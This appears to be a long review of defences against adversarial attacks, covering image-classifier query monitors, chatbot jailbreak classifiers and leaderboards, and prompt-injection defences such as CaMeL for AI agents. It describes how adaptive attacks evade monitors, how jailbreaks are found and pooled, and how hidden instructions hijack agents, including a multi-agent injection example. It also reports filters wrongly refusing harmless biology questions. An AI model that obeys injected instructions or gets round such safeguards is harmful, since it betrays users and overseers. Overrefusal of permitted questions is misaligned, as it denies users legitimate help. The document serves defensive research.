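Larger networks have narrowed the gap. The most robust model that Djilani and colleagues tested kept 59.56% accuracy on ImageNet against an attacker who knew its weights. It has about 197 million weights, nearly eight times as many as PubDef's ResNet-50. A defender who has the resources to use such a network gets similar protection without keeping anything secret.

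PubDef's evaluation was more demanding than most because it used robust models as attack sources. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models. The best attack from an undefended source raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points on average, while the best attack from a defended source raised it by 17.19. Earlier evaluations that used only undefended sources had therefore understated the danger by a factor of up to 3.73. Hiding whether a model has a defence helped very little, since in their calculations an attacker who knew gained at most about one point.

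### When the limits fail

If the weights leak, PubDef offers no protection. Sitawarin and colleagues found that projected gradient descent with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%.

They also tested the Square attack, which makes random changes to square patches and uses the model's confidence scores to decide which changes to keep. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The "noise" rows give results with an existing defence added, which slightly randomises every query.

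| Model | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

A hundred queries are enough to seriously weaken PubDef when it is used alone. Adding noise makes it as robust as adversarial training but removes most of its advantage in clean accuracy. Withholding the confidence scores also helps. After 1,000 queries, an attack given only labels still needed an average change of about 12/255 to fool PubDef, more than the usual limit of 8/255.

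A cap on queries per account may not prevent this. If the cap is 100 queries, an attacker with ten accounts can still run the 1,000-query attack. A defender who relies on PubDef therefore also needs a way to detect query attacks as they happen.

### Whether query monitoring has held up

Query attacks usually submit many nearly identical pictures, so a monitor can store past queries and look for close matches. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea and proposed combining it with a defence against transfer attacks. Its monitor kept a separate history for each account, and *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that an attacker can evade this with fake accounts. A later monitor, Blacklight, compares each query with those of all users.

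Monitors catch attackers who make no effort to hide. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), simple detectors that stored the last 50 queries usually caught a standard attack at its second query. But in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used adaptive attacks to raise the success rate against four monitors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%. Blacklight also failed to detect a newer attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

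Part of the difficulty is that a monitor has to tolerate ordinary users whose pictures look alike. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a simple monitor that rounds each of a picture's $d$ values to the nearest step and raises an alarm if every rounded value matches an earlier query. Suppose the attacker adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of $\beta$ steps to each value. If the monitor's false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, their argument implies that

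$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\big(1 - q^d\big), \qquad q = 2\Phi\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big) - 1,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the noise moves a given value by less than half a step. The formula they print is looser, because it uses the chance that every value moves by more than half a step instead of the chance that at least one does.

With 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor can catch up to 99.8% of attack queries when $\beta = 0.1$, but only 8% when $\beta = 0.15$. Rounding more coarsely would catch more attack queries but also match more innocent pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera. Real monitors compare parts of pictures and accept partial matches, so their detection rates fall less abruptly, but Hooda and colleagues found the same trade-off in Blacklight and another monitor.

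Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reduce false alarms by testing how the model's confidence changes across similar queries. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence follows a pattern over time, which they do not expect in camera frames. Their monitor collects similar queries, using secret random rounding to make evasion harder, and then tests for the pattern. It caught nearly all queries from five attacks, with an average false-positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Blacklight's rates at its recommended settings were 31% and 42%, mostly because it flagged camera frames that the researchers had mixed in.

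Lee and colleagues also tried the adaptive strategy that Feng and colleagues had developed, and it never succeeded against the first check within 50,000 queries. This may have been a weak test, since it covered only 20 pictures from each dataset. Against Blacklight, the same attacks never succeeded on CIFAR-10 and succeeded at most 55% of the time on ImageNet, well below what Feng and colleagues had reported. The test also didn't include an attacker who tries to disguise the pattern in the confidence scores. The new monitor is clearly better at telling attackers from cameras, but it's too early to say that it stops an attacker who has studied it.

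### Attackers who train their own model

An attacker can also avoid repeated queries by training a substitute model and attacking that. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could probably do this, perhaps using the target's answers as labels. Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed published attacks and found that knowing the training data or the training process can largely make up for having no access to the model.

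Monitoring makes copying a model harder. Hooda and colleagues cite a monitor that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. But *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv* (2025), a set of lecture slides, calls current defences against model stealing "not effective".

PubDef's evaluation includes a limited test of this threat. The researchers trained a few of the source models themselves, one for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, and the defence resisted attacks from these about as well as attacks from the others. But these were ordinary models. Another PubDef model would be a more dangerous substitute, and an attacker could train one with the published code. Fenaux and colleagues' results suggest that using the same defence in the substitute would help the attacker, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes families of robust models that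 share weaknesses. Sitawarin and colleagues don't report a test against a second PubDef model, so it's unclear how much protection would remain if many companies adopted the method and one of them released its model.

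## Chatbots and requests for help with weapons

A company that runs a chatbot can keep the weights secret and monitor queries, as an image service can. But it knows much less in advance about what an attack will look like, because users can type anything. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a network trained to write text. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about how to make a chemical weapon. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to answer anyway.

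### Why free text has no allowed set

With images, the defender assumes the attacker can make only small changes to a harmless original, but a dangerous request has no such original. The attacker wants a certain answer and can use any text that produces it, in any language and at any length. No known measure of distance between texts separates the wordings that ask for the same thing from those that don't.

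A short list of known techniques can be combined into a huge number of attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and counted over $10^8$ valid combinations. Trying them all on a single question, at one per second, would take more than three years. The list also leaves out techniques that nobody has published yet.

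A defender might instead try to list the harmful requests, but experts don't fully agree on those either. Timm and colleagues had two specialists rate each of 180 technical requests. In chemistry and explosives, the specialists partly disagreed about which requests were feasible and harmful, perhaps because the same procedures have uses in industry and teaching.

### Counting only some failures

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) let the attacker type anything but defended only against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their defence, developed at Anthropic, aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in one of these fields.

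Let $a_i(s)$ be the amount of detail that method $s$ extracts on question $i$, as a share of what a model without safeguards would give. A defender who cares about every leak has to keep the first of these quantities low, while a defender who cares only about methods that work on every question has to keep the second low:

$$\max_s \max_i a_i(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_s \min_i a_i(s).$$

Suppose the attacker's only method extracts 90% of the detail on nine questions and nothing on the tenth. The first quantity is then 0.9 and the second is 0. Sharma and colleagues' definition is a little less forgiving to the defender than the second formula, since it requires the attack to succeed on the vast majority of questions rather than all.

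They justify this threshold by the attacker they fear most, a non-expert who uses the model to do an expert's work. Such a person needs specific instructions for many steps and can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would leave gaps that a non-expert couldn't fill.

Arithmetic supports this for long projects. If a project needs ten correct answers and a method has a 60% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per answer, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time.

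But the calculation depends on who is asking. A trained chemist who is missing one step needs only one answer, and a 60% chance of getting it is quite good. A non-expert can also tell when the model has refused, even if they can't tell when it is wrong, so they know when to try again. The argument is weaker still for hacking, which the original defence didn't cover, because an attacker can often run a piece of code to see at once whether it works. The argument also rests on published threat models rather than on measurements of what people achieve with partial help, so the threshold is more assumed than measured.

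### Written rules and two classifiers

The defence starts with a constitution, a set of written rules for what the chatbot may and may not discuss. The published example for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found it essential to list permitted topics as well as forbidden ones, because this limits how many harmless requests the system refuses.

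A language model without safety training then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, add known jailbreak techniques, generate new attacks automatically, and include a large pool of harmless text. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

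The researchers used this data to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Waiting for the whole answer would make the judgement easier, but users read the text as the model writes it, and the system can't take back what they have already seen.

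To test an early prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, an exercise known as red teaming, and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six.

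One report seemed to succeed at first, but it had benefited from a fault in the surrounding software that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a classifier failure, but they sensibly conclude that red teamers should test the whole system, since a real attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a lighter version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. The red teamers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, so their results are not evidence that the lighter version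 would withstand the same effort.

### Judging the whole exchange

Later red teaming exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This gives the classifier more information, since an answer's meaning can depend on the question.

A high-risk failure meant that one attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the new one had 2 in 226,000. The new design's failure rate was less than half the older one's, but the counts are small. If every query to either design had the same small chance of a high-risk failure, a result at least this favourable to the new design would still occur about a quarter of the time.

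The new classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues brought this down by screening every exchange with a cheaper classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to the expensive one. If the screen costs $c_1$ per exchange, the full check costs $c_2$, and the screen passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In their first version of this cascade, the screen used about a third as much compute as the full check and passed on about 10% of exchanges. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute per exchange is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the screen accounts for 77% of it. The screen can be oversensitive because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the full check.

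They then replaced the screen with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it is a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot already computes as it writes. For one mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of real traffic, so the average compute fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the previous figure.

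Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward predicting a 50% chance of harm during the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the token at position $t$ a weight proportional to $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. A position with an average score of $-4$ gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with an average of 3, so the harmless beginning has little effect on training. The same rule heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless answer.

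When the probe passes an exchange to the full classifier, the system combines their scores with nearly equal weight. The combined score did better than either alone on recorded attacks, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | High-risk failures | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
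| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then full check | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full check | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent 1,736 hours on the last system. None found a method that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and the one high-risk failure took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the system in the first row had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new design.

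A footnote in the same paper shows that a clean red-teaming result does not rule out universal jailbreaks, meaning jailbreaks that get a system to answer every question. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the third system in the table either, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean result comes from the same kind of programme.

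Participants found no full universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. If they find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, this result shows, with 95% confidence, only that one takes more than about 580 hours on average, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. That much work would discourage a casual attacker, but a determined group could do it. There is also no proof that the system is secure, although the theorem on prompt filters doesn't directly apply to a system that also reads the chatbot's answers and internal state.

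### The price of a jailbreak

A defender who can't rule out jailbreaks can still try to make them expensive to find. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks the models behind chatbots by the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of their building blocks at random, and an experienced red teamer chose 500 more. They tested these on 360 harmful questions about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear and explosive weapons. They eliminated most of the combinations in early rounds that used few questions. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the questions in at least one field. The estimated price of finding a combination that works is roughly the cost of testing one random combination divided by the share that work, with a correction for near-duplicates.

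| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than \$14,000 |

The \$14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because a thousand failures show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 random combinations work, but can't show that none do. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "not a certificate of safety" and notes that the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

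The prices also exclude all methods that adjust an attack to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left these out because these were too expensive to run on this scale, but they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore exposes weak safeguards well but is much less informative about strong ones. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the leaderboard's attacks. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI.

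Safeguards can also be compared by how much working time it takes to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker says that breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse, and that the difficulty varies a lot between kinds of harm. The speaker credits the improvement in some safeguards to targeted spending by companies, not to the models' growing abilities. If that is right, the differences in FAR.AI's table mostly reflect how much each company chose to spend on safeguards.

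Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these figures for models it reported on in mid-November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In Gray Swan's public contest later that month, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

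Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, repeated attempts can make a break likely. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards at least once, and about a 77% chance of breaking its biological ones. But a defender who counts only universal jailbreaks would not treat a single break as a failure. A company that closes accounts after a few flagged attempts would also stop many people before their fiftieth.

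### Harmless questions that the filters block

A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic affects some users more than others. If one exchange in a thousand concerns biology close to the forbidden topics, the filter could refuse half of those and still refuse only 0.05% of the total.

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tests chatbots with 542 questions written by specialists. A model open to the public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless but often close to dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later. Anthropic had apparently relaxed its filters, but the model still refused about 99% of the dangerous questions. Grok 4.7 answered 97% to 99% of the harmless questions, but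 its refusal rate for dangerous ones fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

Opus 5.5 is unusually strict. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, published in July, even the most restrictive of the 52 models tested answered 75% of the harmless questions. Most of the wrong refusals were of questions closely related to dangerous topics, and SecureBio concludes that developers could reduce them by defining the boundary better. That seems plausible, although the experts' disagreement over FAR.AI's questions suggests that some of the boundary will stay unclear.

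These tests use plain questions and no jailbreaks, so they don't measure how well a model resists attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose from 46% to 74% in the months before July, and it did no worse on harmless ones. FAR.AI could still find a universal jailbreak for the model that month, at an estimated cost of \$278.

### Harm below the threshold

A defence that aims to stop universal jailbreaks may let smaller leaks through. In the first red-teaming exercise, participants extracted some harmful information, and a skilled attacker may need only one answer. Sharma and colleagues would reply that such a person is already dangerous and that the model adds the most danger when it helps people who couldn't otherwise proceed. Their classifiers also examine every request, so they can catch smaller leaks too, but nobody has promised to stop them all.

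The US government has apparently applied a stricter standard to hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged narrow jailbreak, limited to hacking, led the government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. They also object that AI companies grade the severity of their own jailbreaks, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to grade leniently. A company can make its record look better by changing which failures count. Since the shutdown, Anthropic has worked with several other companies on a published severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a published scale for weapons too, with an independent body doing the grading.

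Several weak methods may also add up to a strong one. Suppose three methods each answer a random six of ten questions. There is a $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, chance that all three miss a given question, and about a 46% chance that together they answer all ten. If all three fail on the same four questions, combining them doesn't help. The real benefit depends on how much their failures overlap, which scoring each method separately doesn't measure. Some attackers could pool what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

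One reply is that the classifiers don't work alone. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report, lists five kinds of protection: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing before release. Monitoring could in principle connect a series of small leaks to one account. It would be less effective against a group that spreads its questions over many accounts, a weakness it shares with query monitors for image classifiers.

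### Attackers who go elsewhere

The hardest objection to answer is that an attacker stopped by one chatbot's filter can try another chatbot. The price that matters is therefore the lowest among all models capable enough for the job. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough, that price is \$58 by FAR.AI's method, and raising the price for Claude from \$14,000 to \$1 million wouldn't change it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse because the user can leave the filter out. SecureBio found that the most cautious open-weight model refused less than half of the dangerous biology questions. It estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful questions for their tests. SecureBio concludes that even the best filters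 on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

The reply is that a delay still has value when the newest model is the most dangerous. Four months could be enough to fix some software flaws that a new model can exploit, though probably not to prepare for a new biological threat. Removing dangerous material from training data can also protect a model after its release, because downloaded copies never learned the material, though users might be able to train it back in. FAR.AI argues that the gap between closed models, at least, is easy to eliminate, because every weakness it found was to a type of attack that other companies already defend against.

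Some specialists have become more hopeful about the filters themselves. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Gleave as someone who has studied adversarial robustness for a decade and was, until recently, fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of its most capable new models, known as frontier models, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which act as filters. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

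The decision is consistent with narrowing the harm that counts. A leak from a more knowledgeable model does more damage, so a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for its successor, even if the filter works as well as before. Anthropic could immediately catch more attacks by making the classifiers stricter. But Opus 5.5 was still refusing 43% of SecureBio's harmless biology questions in early November, and Anthropic had been trying to reduce such refusals.

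## Agents that read untrusted text

A chatbot's filters guard against its own users, but an AI agent also has to guard against strangers. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that send emails, pay bills or edit files. While working for its user, it reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such a text. For example, the attacker might add a line to an email telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address.

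In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the weakness to how these systems feed text to the model. The user's request and the stranger's email arrive in one stream of tokens, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and treat the rest only as information.

The attacker can write anything, so the defender again can't assume a small set of possible attacks. The defender can instead limit what a successful attack can do. The model may still follow the hidden instruction, but the software around it blocks it from sending the inbox.

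### Why training has not settled it

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the text it reads, or add a filter that looks for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Many of the original tests reused a fixed list of known attacks, and a defence can pass such a test by recognising familiar wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter named PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The filter stopped every attack from a fixed list, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that adaptive attacks on web-browsing agents succeeded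 about 92% of the time, averaged over 21 defence set-ups.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training against attacks helped only when developers recomputed the attacks as the model learned. The trained defences that Nasr's team broke had used attacks prepared in advance. Collecting more such attacks may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times.

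### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that relies on ordinary code to limit the damage. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The reading model handles the untrusted text, has no tools, and can only return a value, such as a date or an email address. A conventional software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

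Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own.

| Step | What happens | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planning model writes the program | Nothing |
| 2 | A tool fetches the meeting notes | The text of the notes |
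| 3 | The reading model extracts the address and the document's name | Both values |
| 4 | A tool fetches the document with that name | Which document it fetches |
| 5 | The interpreter checks the policy, and if the check passes, a tool sends the email | The recipient and the document, within what the policy allows |

Separating the two models doesn't stop this attack. The program still sends one email, as planned, but to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore has the interpreter record where every value came from. The address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it and anything computed from it as untrusted.

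The policy applies at step 5, just before the email goes out. A simple policy lets the agent send the email if the user already trusts the recipient, and otherwise asks the user to approve it. If Bob is a known contact, the agent can email his real address without asking. If the email is addressed to the attacker, the user sees a request to approve an unfamiliar recipient.

The attacker could instead change only the document's name, so that Bob receives the payroll file. Checking the recipient would miss this. But the interpreter also records who may read each value (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*), so a policy can refuse to send a file to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. If Bob may read both files, this policy won't stop the attack, and he will get the wrong one.

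### What the design guarantees

Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted text, and $P(u)$ the program that the planning model writes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define a property called control-flow integrity, which amounts to

$$\text{calls}(u,d) \in \text{Paths}\big(P(u)\big) \quad \text{for every } d,$$

where $\text{Paths}(P(u))$ contains every sequence of tool calls that the program permits. CaMeL also requires each call to pass the policy. Hidden text can affect which of the program's branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a call that the program doesn't contain.

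This is a worst-case guarantee over all possible texts, and it relies on an enforced limit. It assumes that the user's request is honest, the interpreter works correctly, and the policy forbids what the user would want forbidden.

The guarantee doesn't make the agent's answers true. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a false review can still corrupt the summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that a summary can pass a hidden instruction on to the user, who may then carry it out.

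It also offers little protection when the user lets untrusted text decide what the agent does. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill as a certain file instructs, whoever controls the file can change the payment. A policy can block the payment, but then the agent can't do what the user asked. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, regard such cases as a limit of any defence that only tracks where data came from. Such requests are also the riskiest for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let untrusted text choose the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds of request.

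The tracking can also miss leaks. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a way that depends on a secret. Garby and colleagues point out that a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. If the program emails a stranger only when the variable has kept its old value, the stranger could learn whether a bank balance exceeds some amount. The attacker doesn't write the program, so this leak requires a careless or compromised planning model, but it shows that the guarantee depends on the code that enforces it being correct.

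### Who writes the policy

CaMeL's designers, whom Willison quotes, acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies that determine which recipients to trust and which files may leave the company. They also acknowledge that people who have to approve too many actions grow tired of checking them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

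Letting the agent's own model write the rules brings back the original problem. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested this in *CapLite* with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Under Progent, in which the model writes a list of permitted actions and updates it as it works, 676 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Under CaMeL, whose designers wrote the policies, 20 succeeded.

Xu and colleagues' own system derives its rules automatically from the tools' descriptions. The model must list every action that changes something before it reads any untrusted text. Code then checks that each recipient, amount, account or web address appears in the user's request. If one doesn't, the system asks the user to confirm it, as it would for Bob's address. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. The guarantee doesn't cover dates, the text of messages or the agent's final answer.

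### How much usefulness agents lose

Most of these systems report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency, with attacks planted in the data. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later tests by other groups found lower rates. Xu and colleagues averaged over their 15 models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code to run all the tasks. Garby and colleagues ran only the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared CaMeL with a version that kept the two models but switched off the policies.

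| Test | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 20 of 13,935 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (policies off) | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw* | Not given | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |

Part of the loss comes from weak planning models. In Xu and colleagues' test, one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of its runs. Within the Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased. Stronger models should therefore lose less, and Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the same trend in their tests.

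The policies themselves cause another part of the loss, which better models may not recover. GPT-5.2 can write the programs, but it completed little more than half as many banking tasks once Garby and colleagues turned the policies on. They also cite a similar system that went from completing 15 of 21 chat tasks to completing 8. Its developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

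The design also needs more computing. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent, partly because its planning model gets up to ten chances to repair a broken program. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. On 17 tasks for such agents, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded about 456,000 tokens of model output with CaMeL and 13,000 without it, although the number of tokens the models read grew by only 64%.

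### Designs from 2026

Several newer systems try to recover the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can declare in advance that it will accept a particular untrusted value, such as a friend's payment details from the friend's website. Hidden text can't influence that decision, because the planning model makes it before the agent reads anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions. Garby and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that their interpreter tracks data correctly.

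These figures are uncertain because they come from only 16 tasks. The margins of error are about 19 percentage points for this agent and 27 for CaMeL. The design also doesn't prevent the planning model from accepting untrusted values too freely, which would weaken the protection.

*SecureClaw* loses less usefulness than CaMeL because it lets the agent choose its next step after each result. It completed 59 of the 97 tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. Of 629 attacks on SecureClaw, 4 succeeded.

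CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at the last step, after the agent has already made changes. The system built by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before any tool runs. For example, a company could require that the agent get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program skips the approval, the system reports that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. Loops are hard to analyse exactly, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

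CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that no planning model reads the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix.

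### Built-in limits or better training

The main argument for building the limit into the system is that nobody knows how to bound the failures of a learned defence. Recent models do resist injections much better than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous model to 2.0% for Opus 5.

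If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.3% of attacks succeed. Attackers don't choose at random, however, and Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade". One planted text can also reach many agents. If a million agents read a poisoned page and one in 10,000 obeys it, the attacker hijacks a hundred of them.

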